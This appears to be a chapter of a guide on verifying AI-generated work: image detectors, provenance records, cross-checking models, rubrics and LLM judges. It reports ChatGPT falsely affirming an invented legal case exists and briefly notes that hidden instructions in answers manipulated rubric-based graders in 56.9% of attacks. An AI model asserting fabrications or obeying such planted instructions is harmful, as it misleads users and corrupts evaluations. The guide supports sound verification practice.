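The weakest check is to run the picture through a detector, a program trained to tell generated images from real ones. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*SciFigDetect*, 2026) tested nine detectors on scientific figures. They collected 72,965 real figures from open-access papers and generated 150,807 similar ones with two image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5.

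Without training on scientific figures, the nine detectors caught between 0.2% and 15.3% of the generated figures. Most classified nearly every figure as real. The one that caught 15.3% also wrongly flagged 11.3% of the real figures, so its warnings were very weak evidence that a figure was generated. The researchers had resized the figures and simplified the colors of diagrams to remove incidental clues, which may have made detection harder than it would be with unaltered files.

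Training on scientific figures helped a lot, but mainly with images from a model that the detector had already seen. These are the averages for all nine detectors:

| Detectors trained on | Nano Banana Pro figures caught | GPT-image-1.5 figures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro figures | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-image-1.5 figures | 26.1% | 87.5% |

After training on figures from both image generators, the best detector, Effort, caught 95.8% of GPT-image-1.5 figures and 92.6% of Nano Banana Pro figures, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real ones. Its accuracy averaged 95.6% across the three groups.

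That accuracy fell to 71.6% when the researchers saved the figures as JPEG files at a quality setting of 95, which normally makes little visible difference. A detector that labelled every figure as generated would score about 67% on the same measure. Bik describes the same difficulty with published photographs, which journals usually compress so heavily that the fine detail from the camera is lost.

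Detectors that anyone can use online have not done well either. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free ones on western blots, images in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein. Half of the 96 blots came from articles published in 2015, and ChatGPT had generated the other half in May 2024. Gosselin first cropped each blot to four bands, then repeated the test with only the middle two:

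| Detector | Generated blots flagged, four bands | Real blots flagged, four bands | Generated blots flagged, two bands | Real blots flagged, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Illuminarty | 34 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 |

Cropping the same images changed the results a lot. The detector Is It AI? flagged nearly all the generated blots with four bands, but also almost half of the real ones. If one blot in 200 were generated, only about one in a hundred of its warnings would be right. Both the image model and the detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

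Even an accurate detector of AI-generated images would not show whether a figure is misleading. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist interviewed by Times Higher Education, points out that AI may sharpen a photograph of a real scene or fill in one corner of it. There is no clear answer to whether such an image is AI-generated. He also notes that an AI illustration can be legitimate if its origin is disclosed, and that a figure edited by conventional means can be seriously misleading.

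### The ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts that had formed in the airways of an 87-year-old man exposed to a forest fire. A measuring tape at the top of the picture showed their size. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that a commenter on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research, noticed that the numbers on the tape did not count up correctly. Between 30 and 40, the legible digits were 1, 3, 4 and 9, with the 3 in the place of the 2.

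The doctors who submitted the image acknowledged using an AI tool to move the tape and said they had not known the journal's rules on altering images. The retraction notice is dated 29 April, 11 days after publication. One of the doctors, Xiangdong Mu, told Retraction Watch that the tape had been crooked and that they had only adjusted its position and angle. He said the clinical information was unchanged and they had sent the original images to the journal.

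Moving a tape in ordinary editing software would not change its numbers, so the AI tool had evidently redrawn at least part of the tape. That made the tape unreliable as a measure of size. The error doesn't show whether the tool also changed the casts, but comparing the published picture with the original photograph would.

The commenter could find the fault just by knowing that the numbers on a tape run in order, without medical training or a detector. Other pictures also have features that must follow a rule, such as the intervals on an axis, the dates on a scan or the colors in a legend. These are worth checking first because image models can get them wrong while the rest of the picture looks convincing. This check would have found nothing if the tool had drawn the numbers correctly.

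### What a signed origin record proves

Because detectors are unreliable, both Gu and Li recommend checking where an image came from. The main technical standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group that develops it. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program creates a record with the image. The record can include the device, the time and any edits.
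2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the contents of the image, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key that belongs to the device or the company behind the software.
4. A reader's software checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If anyone has changed the image since the signing, the two hashes will differ.

When another program that supports the standard edits the image, it can add a new signed record that refers to the old one. If the doctors' camera and AI tool had both added signed records, the medical journal's editors could have seen before publication that the tool had altered the photograph.

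A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record's statements about an image, and that the image has not changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true or that the image matches its caption. For example, a camera can produce a valid record for a photograph of a screen displaying a fake image.

A missing record proves very little, because many cameras and programs don't create one, and taking a screenshot or uploading a picture to a website often removes it. A signed record might show which program drew the bicycle memo's bar chart and when, but it would be just as valid if the model had made up all five sales figures.

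## Cross-checking against independent sources and other models

A reader who can't get the data behind a claim can still check it against another source, another model or a second answer from the same model. How much this helps depends on whether the check is independent, meaning that its errors don't have the same cause as the errors it is meant to catch. For example, two newspapers that report the same sales figure support each other if they made separate inquiries, but not if both copied it from one press release.

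### What agreement is worth

Suppose two checkers each judge whether the claims in the bicycle shops' memo are true, and each is wrong about 20% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the claims. Usually the overlap is larger, because a claim that misleads one checker tends to mislead the other. For two checkers with the same error rate *e*, the probability that both are wrong is

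*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers are wrong about exactly the same claims. The second term is the covariance of the errors, which is the overlap beyond what chance would produce. With *e* = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Both right | Share of agreements that are wrong |
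|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |

One checker is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors of two such checkers have a correlation of 0.5, accepting only the verdicts on which they agree reduces the error rate to 14%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of the formula for checkers with different error rates. With rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers would be wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors were unrelated, but on 5% if the worse checker also made every mistake the better one made.

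Two checkers that are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no judgment, but they can give different wrong answers if they have to supply the answer themselves. Suppose Belgian sales really grew by 19%, and one checker answers 34% and the other 28%. Comparing the answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. In the middle row of the table, if the checkers gave the same wrong answer in only half the cases where both were wrong, a comparison would miss 6% of errors instead of 12%.

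### Copies from the same chatbot

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers tried to support cases invented by ChatGPT with more text from ChatGPT. They cited the cases in a filing on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the court could not find several of them either and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to supply copies.

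The lawyers filed copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. Charlotin notes in his database that ChatGPT had also generated the copies of the invented decisions. These copies named real judges and quoted earlier decisions, several of which were also invented. One invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when he had asked.

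Checks outside ChatGPT contradicted its answer. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic. No party of that name had appeared in the court since it introduced electronic filing in 2010. The docket number belonged to another case, and so did the citation to the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals court decisions.

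Before at least one of the two filings, Schwartz ran an independent check by searching for the full text of *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He testified that when Avianca's lawyers reported the same problem, he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. That can explain a failed search for an obscure document, but a decision with a Federal Reporter citation should be easy to find. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 jointly.

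### Asking the same model again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In a method called self-consistency, a user or program asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Some systems also treat the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. Repeating the question can expose a mistake that occurs in only some of the answers, but if the model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

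*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested its title question with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three OpenAI models, asking each question 50 times. One of the question sets, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. In 77% of the results for this set, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to the same question matched, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

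That agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 52% of the time when agreement was high and roughly a third of the time when it was lower. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, but its answers agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Across all the models and both sets of questions, agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59.

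Some of the agreement came from how the questions were laid out. When Ding reordered the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Running an identical prompt fifty times would never have revealed this, because the options would have been in the same order each time. Rewording a question or rearranging its options is therefore a somewhat better test than repeating it.

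GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller test of newer models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those questions. Both tests used only multiple-choice questions and competition math, and some of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong.

Repeated sampling is more useful for deciding what to check first. If a model puts Belgian growth at 34%, 21% and 28% in three attempts, at least two of the answers are wrong.

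### Asking other models

A different model may not have learned the same mistake, but it can still miss errors. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) describes a California lawyer who used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The brief still contained 21 fabrications, and the lawyer had to pay a $10,000 sanction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

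Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two strong models make fewer mistakes than two weak ones, but when both are wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

When models share errors, a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 60% above, which comes from pairs of models, but it also indicates that many errors were shared.

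The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose the correct answer. The vote scored lower than Gemini partly because models shared errors and partly because the panel included models that scored below 60%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model to trust.

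Adding another model could not remove a cause of error in some of the hardest questions. Two of the ten hardest were about a 2014 resolution that the researchers had not given the models, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Giving one model the missing document would have been a better check than asking a sixteenth model without it.

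### How many opinions a panel contains

The same correlation *r* shows how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If *k* checkers have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, meaning groups of related models from one developer. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to the judgment in a support check. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models someone added, the total would not exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

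All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Unanimity was still a useful sign, because the majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of the other pairs. The test counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and it included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible.

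Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

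The formula for two checkers helps explain the small effect. If each is wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one checker with one that is wrong 15% of the time, while the correlation stays at 0.36, lowers that chance to 8.1%. Replacing a checker with a more accurate one from the same family can therefore help as much as replacing it with an equally accurate one from another family.

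Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. On yes-or-no answers, this test caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the data set. It can't catch errors where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

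### When agreement between models helps

The best evidence for asking several models comes from math. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem once, without seeing one another's work. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, their most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the most common answer from one model asked 32 times. The other models may have been better at math, but when Liu compared panels with the same individual accuracy, different models still beat one repeated model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

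All four models agreed on 85% of a larger set of math problems, and their shared answers were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

These results are compatible with the disappointing ones because two models can fail on the same question and still give different answers. The average error correlation was 0.47 between Liu's models and 0.39 in Kohli's panel, although the questions were different. But the wrong answers in math were scattered over many values, so they rarely formed a majority. On GPQA, some wrong answers came from a habit all the models shared, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

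Agreement between models is therefore strongest under these conditions:

- Many wrong answers are possible, and none is especially tempting.
- Each model works from the original material and does not see the others' answers.
- The models are of similar quality. Liu found that a vote does not beat the best model when the others are much weaker.

The bicycle shops could meet the first two conditions by giving a second model the trade association's file and asking it to calculate Belgian growth in 2025. Asking "Is 34% correct?" would be a weaker check, because it allows only two answers and suggests one of them.

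### Reading what others say about a source

Outside sources can be free of errors that models share. One way to use them is lateral reading, education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew's term for how professional fact-checkers assess unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up who ran the site and what others had written about it, instead of studying the site itself. A site's owner controls its design, its "About" page and its list of references, so these are weak evidence of its reliability.

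For a claim in a document, lateral reading might go as follows:

1. Leave the document and search for the person or organization behind the claim.
2. Find out what they do, who pays them and whether they were in a position to know.
3. Search for the claim itself in neutral terms, such as "cargo bike sales Belgium 2025". Including "34%" would favor pages that repeat the figure.
4. Follow each page that supports the claim back to whoever first measured or observed it.

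The last step guards against circular sourcing, in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but all depend on one original. Suppose five news sites report that Belgian sales rose by 34%, all taking the figure from the trade association's press release. If the association made a mistake, all five will be wrong, so *r* is 1 and the formula for panels gives 5 / (1 + 4) = 1, which means the five sites count as one independent source.

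Copies often share details that separate work would be unlikely to produce, such as the same phrase, spelling mistake or unusual starting date. Exact agreement can also be a sign of copying. Two organizations that counted sales separately would probably get slightly different totals, so reports of 32% and 34% growth from separate counts would be better evidence that sales grew strongly than five reports of exactly 34%.

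The original may even be the text the reader is trying to check. If someone publishes the memo online and another site repeats its growth figure, a later search will find that site and seem to confirm the memo. *Varghese* entered two legal databases in a similar way, through the judge's opinion about the fraud. Publication dates can help, since a page that appeared after the memo may have copied from it.

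Models with web search can also agree because they used the same source. If two of them answer 34% after reading the same press release, their agreement shows that they read it correctly but adds no evidence about sales. A reader should therefore compare the pages the models cite as well as their answers.

### Choosing a second check

The choice of a second check should start with a guess about what could have gone wrong. A check that depends on the same thing will probably miss the error, however careful it is. These are some common cases:

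| Suspected cause of error | A check that shares it | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a study | Asking a chatbot whether the study exists | Looking it up in the journal's table of contents |
| The model's knowledge is out of date | Asking another model without web access | Opening a current source |
| The model misread a long report | Giving a second model the first model's summary | Giving it the report itself |
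| The wording of the question suggested the answer | Putting the same question to other models | Asking a neutral question, or the opposite one |
| A formula uses the wrong cells | Recalculating the same spreadsheet | Working out the figure separately from the raw data |
| The source miscounted | Finding more pages that quote it | Finding a count by another organization |

Users often overlook how the wording of a question can bias the answer. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy extended the deadline for suing, then asked it for cases that supported this argument. He could have asked neutrally whether bankruptcy affects the deadline and requested cases on both sides. His original wording would also have pushed another chatbot to produce supportive cases, whether or not any existed.

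A check can miss an error if it relies on the same data as the original answer. A second model that recalculates the growth rate of bicycle sales from the association's file could catch the first model's arithmetic mistake, but it would miss an error in the file. Import records might reveal that error because someone else compiled them for another purpose. But they count bicycles entering the country, so they could differ from sales even if the file is correct, because shops may still have unsold stock.

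If the two checks disagree, the shops should find out why by comparing which bicycles, months and sellers each source includes. Suppose the file gives growth of 34% and the import records give 19%. Averaging them to 26.5% would produce a figure neither source supports. If the association added online shops to its figures in 2025, recalculating growth without them might close most of the gap.

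## Rules, reconciliations and rubrics as substitutes for tests

Programmers often write a test before the code it tests. People who ask a model for a document can also list beforehand what it must contain and which figures must agree. Checks based on the finished document are more likely to share its errors, as happened when models wrote tests from faulty code.

Vague requirements have to be made specific before anyone can check them. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives the example of a chatbot that should be "accurate". This could mean that its documents support every factual claim, that its dates and numbers match those documents, and that it declines to answer when the documents don't contain enough information. A program can compare the dates and numbers, but the other two requirements usually need a person or an LLM judge.

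### Format, completeness and range rules

The most mechanical rules check that the required parts are present and in the right form. The bicycle shops could require that the memo fit on two pages, give a year and a source for every sales figure, and include a section on repair costs. A program can apply such rules almost instantly, but it could pass a section that has the right heading and no useful content.

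Rules can also allow alternatives. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices. In one example, the model may start writing if it has the device's category and either the device's type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the input contains a safety-critical term, the rules also require a type of failure and a risk class.

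A range rule limits the values a number can take. Suppose the permitted dose of a drug is 250 to 1,000 mg and a doctor means to prescribe 500 mg. The rule would reject a mistaken entry of 5,000 mg but accept one of 400 mg.

### Reconciliations

A reconciliation compares figures that have to agree. Total debits must equal total credits in bookkeeping, and the rows of a table must add up to its stated total. The GRIM test for impossible averages works on the same principle.

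The size of a mismatch can help locate the error. If someone types sales of 16,592 as 16,952, the total will be off by 360. Swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so a difference divisible by 9 is a reason to look for swapped digits.

Reconciliations miss errors that affect both sides equally. The books still balance if someone records a payment in the wrong account or omits it altogether.

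### Changing the input

Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the input changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Commey gives the example of rewording a question, which shouldn't change the answer. Testers can also make a change that should alter the answer by a known amount.

The growth figure in the memo came from sales of 12,400 in 2024 and 16,592 in 2025. If the shops add 1,000 to the 2025 figure in a copy of the file, growth should rise by

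1,000 / 12,400 = 8 percentage points,

from 34% to 42%. If the model still reports 34%, it probably took the figure from somewhere else or used the wrong rows. Because models can give different answers to the same request, the shops should repeat the test or rerun the script that did the calculation.

The choice of change matters. Doubling all the sales figures should leave growth at 34%, but a formula that wrongly divides by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one would also pass this check, because it would give 25% both before and after.

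### Five checks for the memo

| Check written in advance | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|
| Every sales figure has a year and a source, and there is a section on repair costs | An invented source, or wrong repair costs |
| The growth rate in the text matches the sales in the chart | Dutch sales used in both places |
| Sales of electric cargo bikes never exceed sales of all electric bikes | Any wrong figure below that limit |
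| Adding 1,000 to 2025 sales raises growth by 8 percentage points | Mistakes in the original file, and claims that don't depend on it |
| The recommendation follows from the evidence on demand, prices and repair costs | A factor nobody listed, such as a planned change in subsidies |

The last check needs a person or an LLM judge, and its wording matters. A criterion such as "recommends selling cargo bikes" would reject a sound memo that advised against selling them.

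If the shops request a similar memo every month, they can reuse the checks whenever they change their instructions to the model. Commey recommends keeping 50 to 200 test cases for this. In one of Commey's experiments, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. It passed 26 of 30 cases with the original prompt but only 9 after Commey added general rules to it.

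### Necessary conditions and certificates

Each check in the table is a necessary condition for a good memo, so a failure shows that something is wrong, but a bad memo could pass all five. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post on checking AI output, makes the same point about physics, where a calculation that violates conservation of energy must be wrong, but one that obeys it may still be wrong.

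Some answers can come with a certificate, extra output that makes the answer much easier to check than to find. Suppose a model advises one shop to stock 10 cargo bikes and 10 ordinary electric bikes, for a profit of €14,000. The shop has €60,000 to spend and room for 20 bikes. A cargo bike costs €4,000 and earns €900, while an ordinary electric bike costs €2,000 and earns €500. For *c* cargo bikes and *e* ordinary ones, the limits on money (in thousands of euros) and space are

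4*c* + 2*e* ≤ 60

*c* + *e* ≤ 20.

The certificate consists of two multipliers, 200 for the first limit and 100 for the second. Multiplying and adding the two lines gives

900*c* + 500*e* ≤ 14,000.

The left side is the shop's profit, so no other mix of bikes can earn more than €14,000. The owner can confirm this in a minute without trying the other mixes.

Machine-checked mathematical proof is the extreme case, in which a program such as Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails.

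A certificate covers only the problem as stated. The certificate above doesn't show that a cargo bike really earns €900. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude.

Most claims in a memo can't have a certificate in this strict sense. The nearest equivalent is a copied passage or a link to a spreadsheet cell.

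### Planting faults to test the checker

Finished office documents can be tested much like code. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 210 editing tasks for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Each task has a verifier, a program that opens the finished file and inspects it without using a language model. The verifiers look for required keywords, check the file's underlying structure, and confirm that certain other parts stayed the same. They don't compare the whole file with a reference answer, because a task can have several good results.

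In one spreadsheet task, the verifier checks that two cells contain formulas that add up costs by category, then recalculates both totals from the data. It rejects a correct total that the agent typed in as a plain number. In a PowerPoint task, the verifier rejects text boxes arranged to look like a table.

To test the verifiers, a doctoral student judged 128 results by hand. The verifiers' verdicts matched the student's on 122 of them (95.31%). The verifiers passed three results that the student failed and failed three that the student passed. In one of the wrongly passed files, the slides were in the right order but the agent had changed their dimensions, which the verifier didn't check.

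These figures don't give the verifiers' detection rate, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 results were bad. Three misses would be about 5% of 64 bad results but 25% of 12.

The researchers measured detection more directly by planting faults. They took 36 files that both the student and the verifiers had passed, and damaged each one in five ways:

| Planted fault | Caught |
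|---|---|
| Error in the requested content | 35 of 36 |
| Damage to the file's structure | 33 of 36 |
| Change to a part that should have stayed the same | 34 of 36 |
| Finished file deleted | 36 of 36 |
| Finished file corrupted | 36 of 36 |

The verifiers caught 174 of the 180 faults (96.67%). They caught 102 of 108 (94%) when missing and corrupted files, which are easy to detect, are excluded.

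Planting errors works without a test oracle because whoever plants an error knows it is there. The bicycle shops could use this method on any checker, including an employee. They would start with a memo they have already verified and make copies with one error in each, such as a growth rate changed to 43% or an omitted "not". They should also include some unaltered copies to measure the false positive rate.

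A small trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a checker catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. A checker that catches swapped digits and missing words may still miss a subtle misreading of a report.

### Combining rules with comparisons of meaning

Exact rules work well for dates and serial numbers but not for sentences, which can express the same fact in many ways. HAIMEDA therefore checks its drafts with two methods. It uses fixed rules to compare dates, numbers and identifiers with the input, treating "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date. For full statements, it combines word overlap with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and flags any that aren't similar enough to anything in the input. Everything runs on a local computer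 because the reports contain confidential data.

Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times, planting false values and statements in some texts and removing information from others:

| What HAIMEDA checked | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required input, before writing | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
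| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

The decline down the table is expected, since a false statement can be very similar to a true one. "The pump failed before the repair" and "The pump failed after the repair" share nearly all their words. The tests also included correct statements, but the researchers don't report how many of those the system flagged, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

In the practical trial, one expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Reports written with the system took 30% less time on average, counting writing, document research and final review. Writing time fell by half, but the final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are too few to show how much time other users would save, and the trial did not measure whether the expert accepted errors too readily.

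### How well LLM judges apply rubrics

Many benchmarks for professional work now use rubrics. *PLawBench* (2026) and *LexRubric* (2026) cover legal tasks, *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) covers financial research reports. Experts usually write or review the criteria, and an LLM judge then decides whether each answer meets them. Each PLawBench question and its rubric together took about three hours of expert time, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers.

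Written criteria can make a judge much more useful. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the steps that an AI agent took toward a diagnosis. The ratings reliably distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones only when the judge had the relevant clinical guideline.

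Some agreement happens by chance. If two graders each mark 90% of criteria as met, choosing at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three of the benchmarks report these averages:

| Benchmark | κ, judge and expert | κ, two experts |
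|---|---|---|
| *PRBench*, judge GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II*, three judges | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *LexRubric*, judge Qwen3.6-27B | 0.59 | not reported |

Judges thus agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, which isn't very well. LexRubric's kappa of 0.59 corresponds to 79% simple agreement, so on a rubric with ten criteria, the judge and an expert would differ on about two. In medicine, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found similar agreement rates, from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

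Disagreement between judges can show which criteria need a person's attention. The three judges in FinResearchBench II disagreed on 616 of 4,052 verdicts, and the human experts also disagreed on 60% of those. Agreement is less informative, partly because models share errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human grades made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

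A Thai study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), had three examiners and 26 LLM judges grade the same law exam answers. Where the grading rules left examiners to judge the quality of reasoning, they split between two defensible readings. Nagl reports that 22 of the 26 LLM judges scored in or near the majority reading and none reproduced the minority one. A panel of LLM judges would therefore have hidden a real disagreement among experts.

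An LLM judge can also apply the criteria but miss a fatal error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model wrote three legal judgments for a professional exam. An LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl therefore recommends defining such errors and their effect on the grade in advance. Nagl also recommends having ordinary code add up the points, because models make arithmetic mistakes.

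Instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate the grader. Nagl reports that they succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders. This matters most when the writer gains from a good score.

### A second judge that passed twice as many papers

The choice of judge can change the result even when the rubric stays the same. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the research papers written by AI agents. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6 of them on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 7 that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

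Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation explains little of the difference between them. The two judges agreed on 81% of individual integrity criteria, with a kappa of only 0.38. The second judge used the same instructions and rubric but ran in different software with different access to files, so the difference may not be due to the model alone. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

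The pass rate was sensitive to small differences in how strict the judge was, because a paper had to meet every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 18 criteria and a paper meets each one independently. If a strict judge passes 90% of criteria, 15% of papers will pass. If a slightly more lenient judge passes 95%, 40% of papers will pass. Comparing two documents with one judge is therefore safer than relying on a fixed pass mark, and both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order.

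### Whether criteria miss what matters

Critics object that rubrics capture what is easy to state and miss qualities such as persuasiveness or good judgment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *JudgmentBench*. For each of 30 legal tasks, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the results with a rubric or chose the better of two.

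The order from the pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from the rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. The better and worse versions received the same number of points on about three-quarters of the rubric's criteria.

The gap is much smaller for single judgments and becomes large when many judgments per task are combined. In single comparisons, lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scored it higher 54.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

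Length also affected the result, because the better versions tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which version was longer in 300 comparisons, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. If that held across all comparisons, removing that share would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's result. But lawyers may have been right to prefer longer work if it covered more, and the rubric scores could depend on length too. The study is therefore decent evidence that these rubrics missed something, though only weak evidence that it was expert judgment.

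Defenders of rubrics reply that a preference for one memo over another doesn't explain why it is better, and that both may be too poor to use. Nagl argues that a rubric states the standard in advance and lets others dispute each decision. It can also give credit for sound reasoning that reaches an unexpected conclusion, and have a person review approaches that nobody foresaw. Nagl would reserve a small part of the score, perhaps a tenth, for qualities the criteria don't cover, provided the grader explains the award in writing.

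The two methods can also work together. The bicycle shops could compare two drafts, choose the more convincing one, and then use the rubric to check whether it still leaves out repair costs.

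## Finding what changed in a document

The bicycle shops asked the model to shorten the opening paragraph of a memo, and it returned the whole memo. On page two, the figure for growth in Belgian sales had changed from 34% to 43%. Comparing the new memo with the old one is enough to find such a change, without outside evidence, because everything after the opening should be the same. But someone who asked only for a shorter opening may not think to reread page two.

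### Why other parts change

To return a whole revised file, a language model has to write the unchanged parts again, and it can drop or alter something at any point. A targeted edit contains only the new text and its location, so the program that applies it leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

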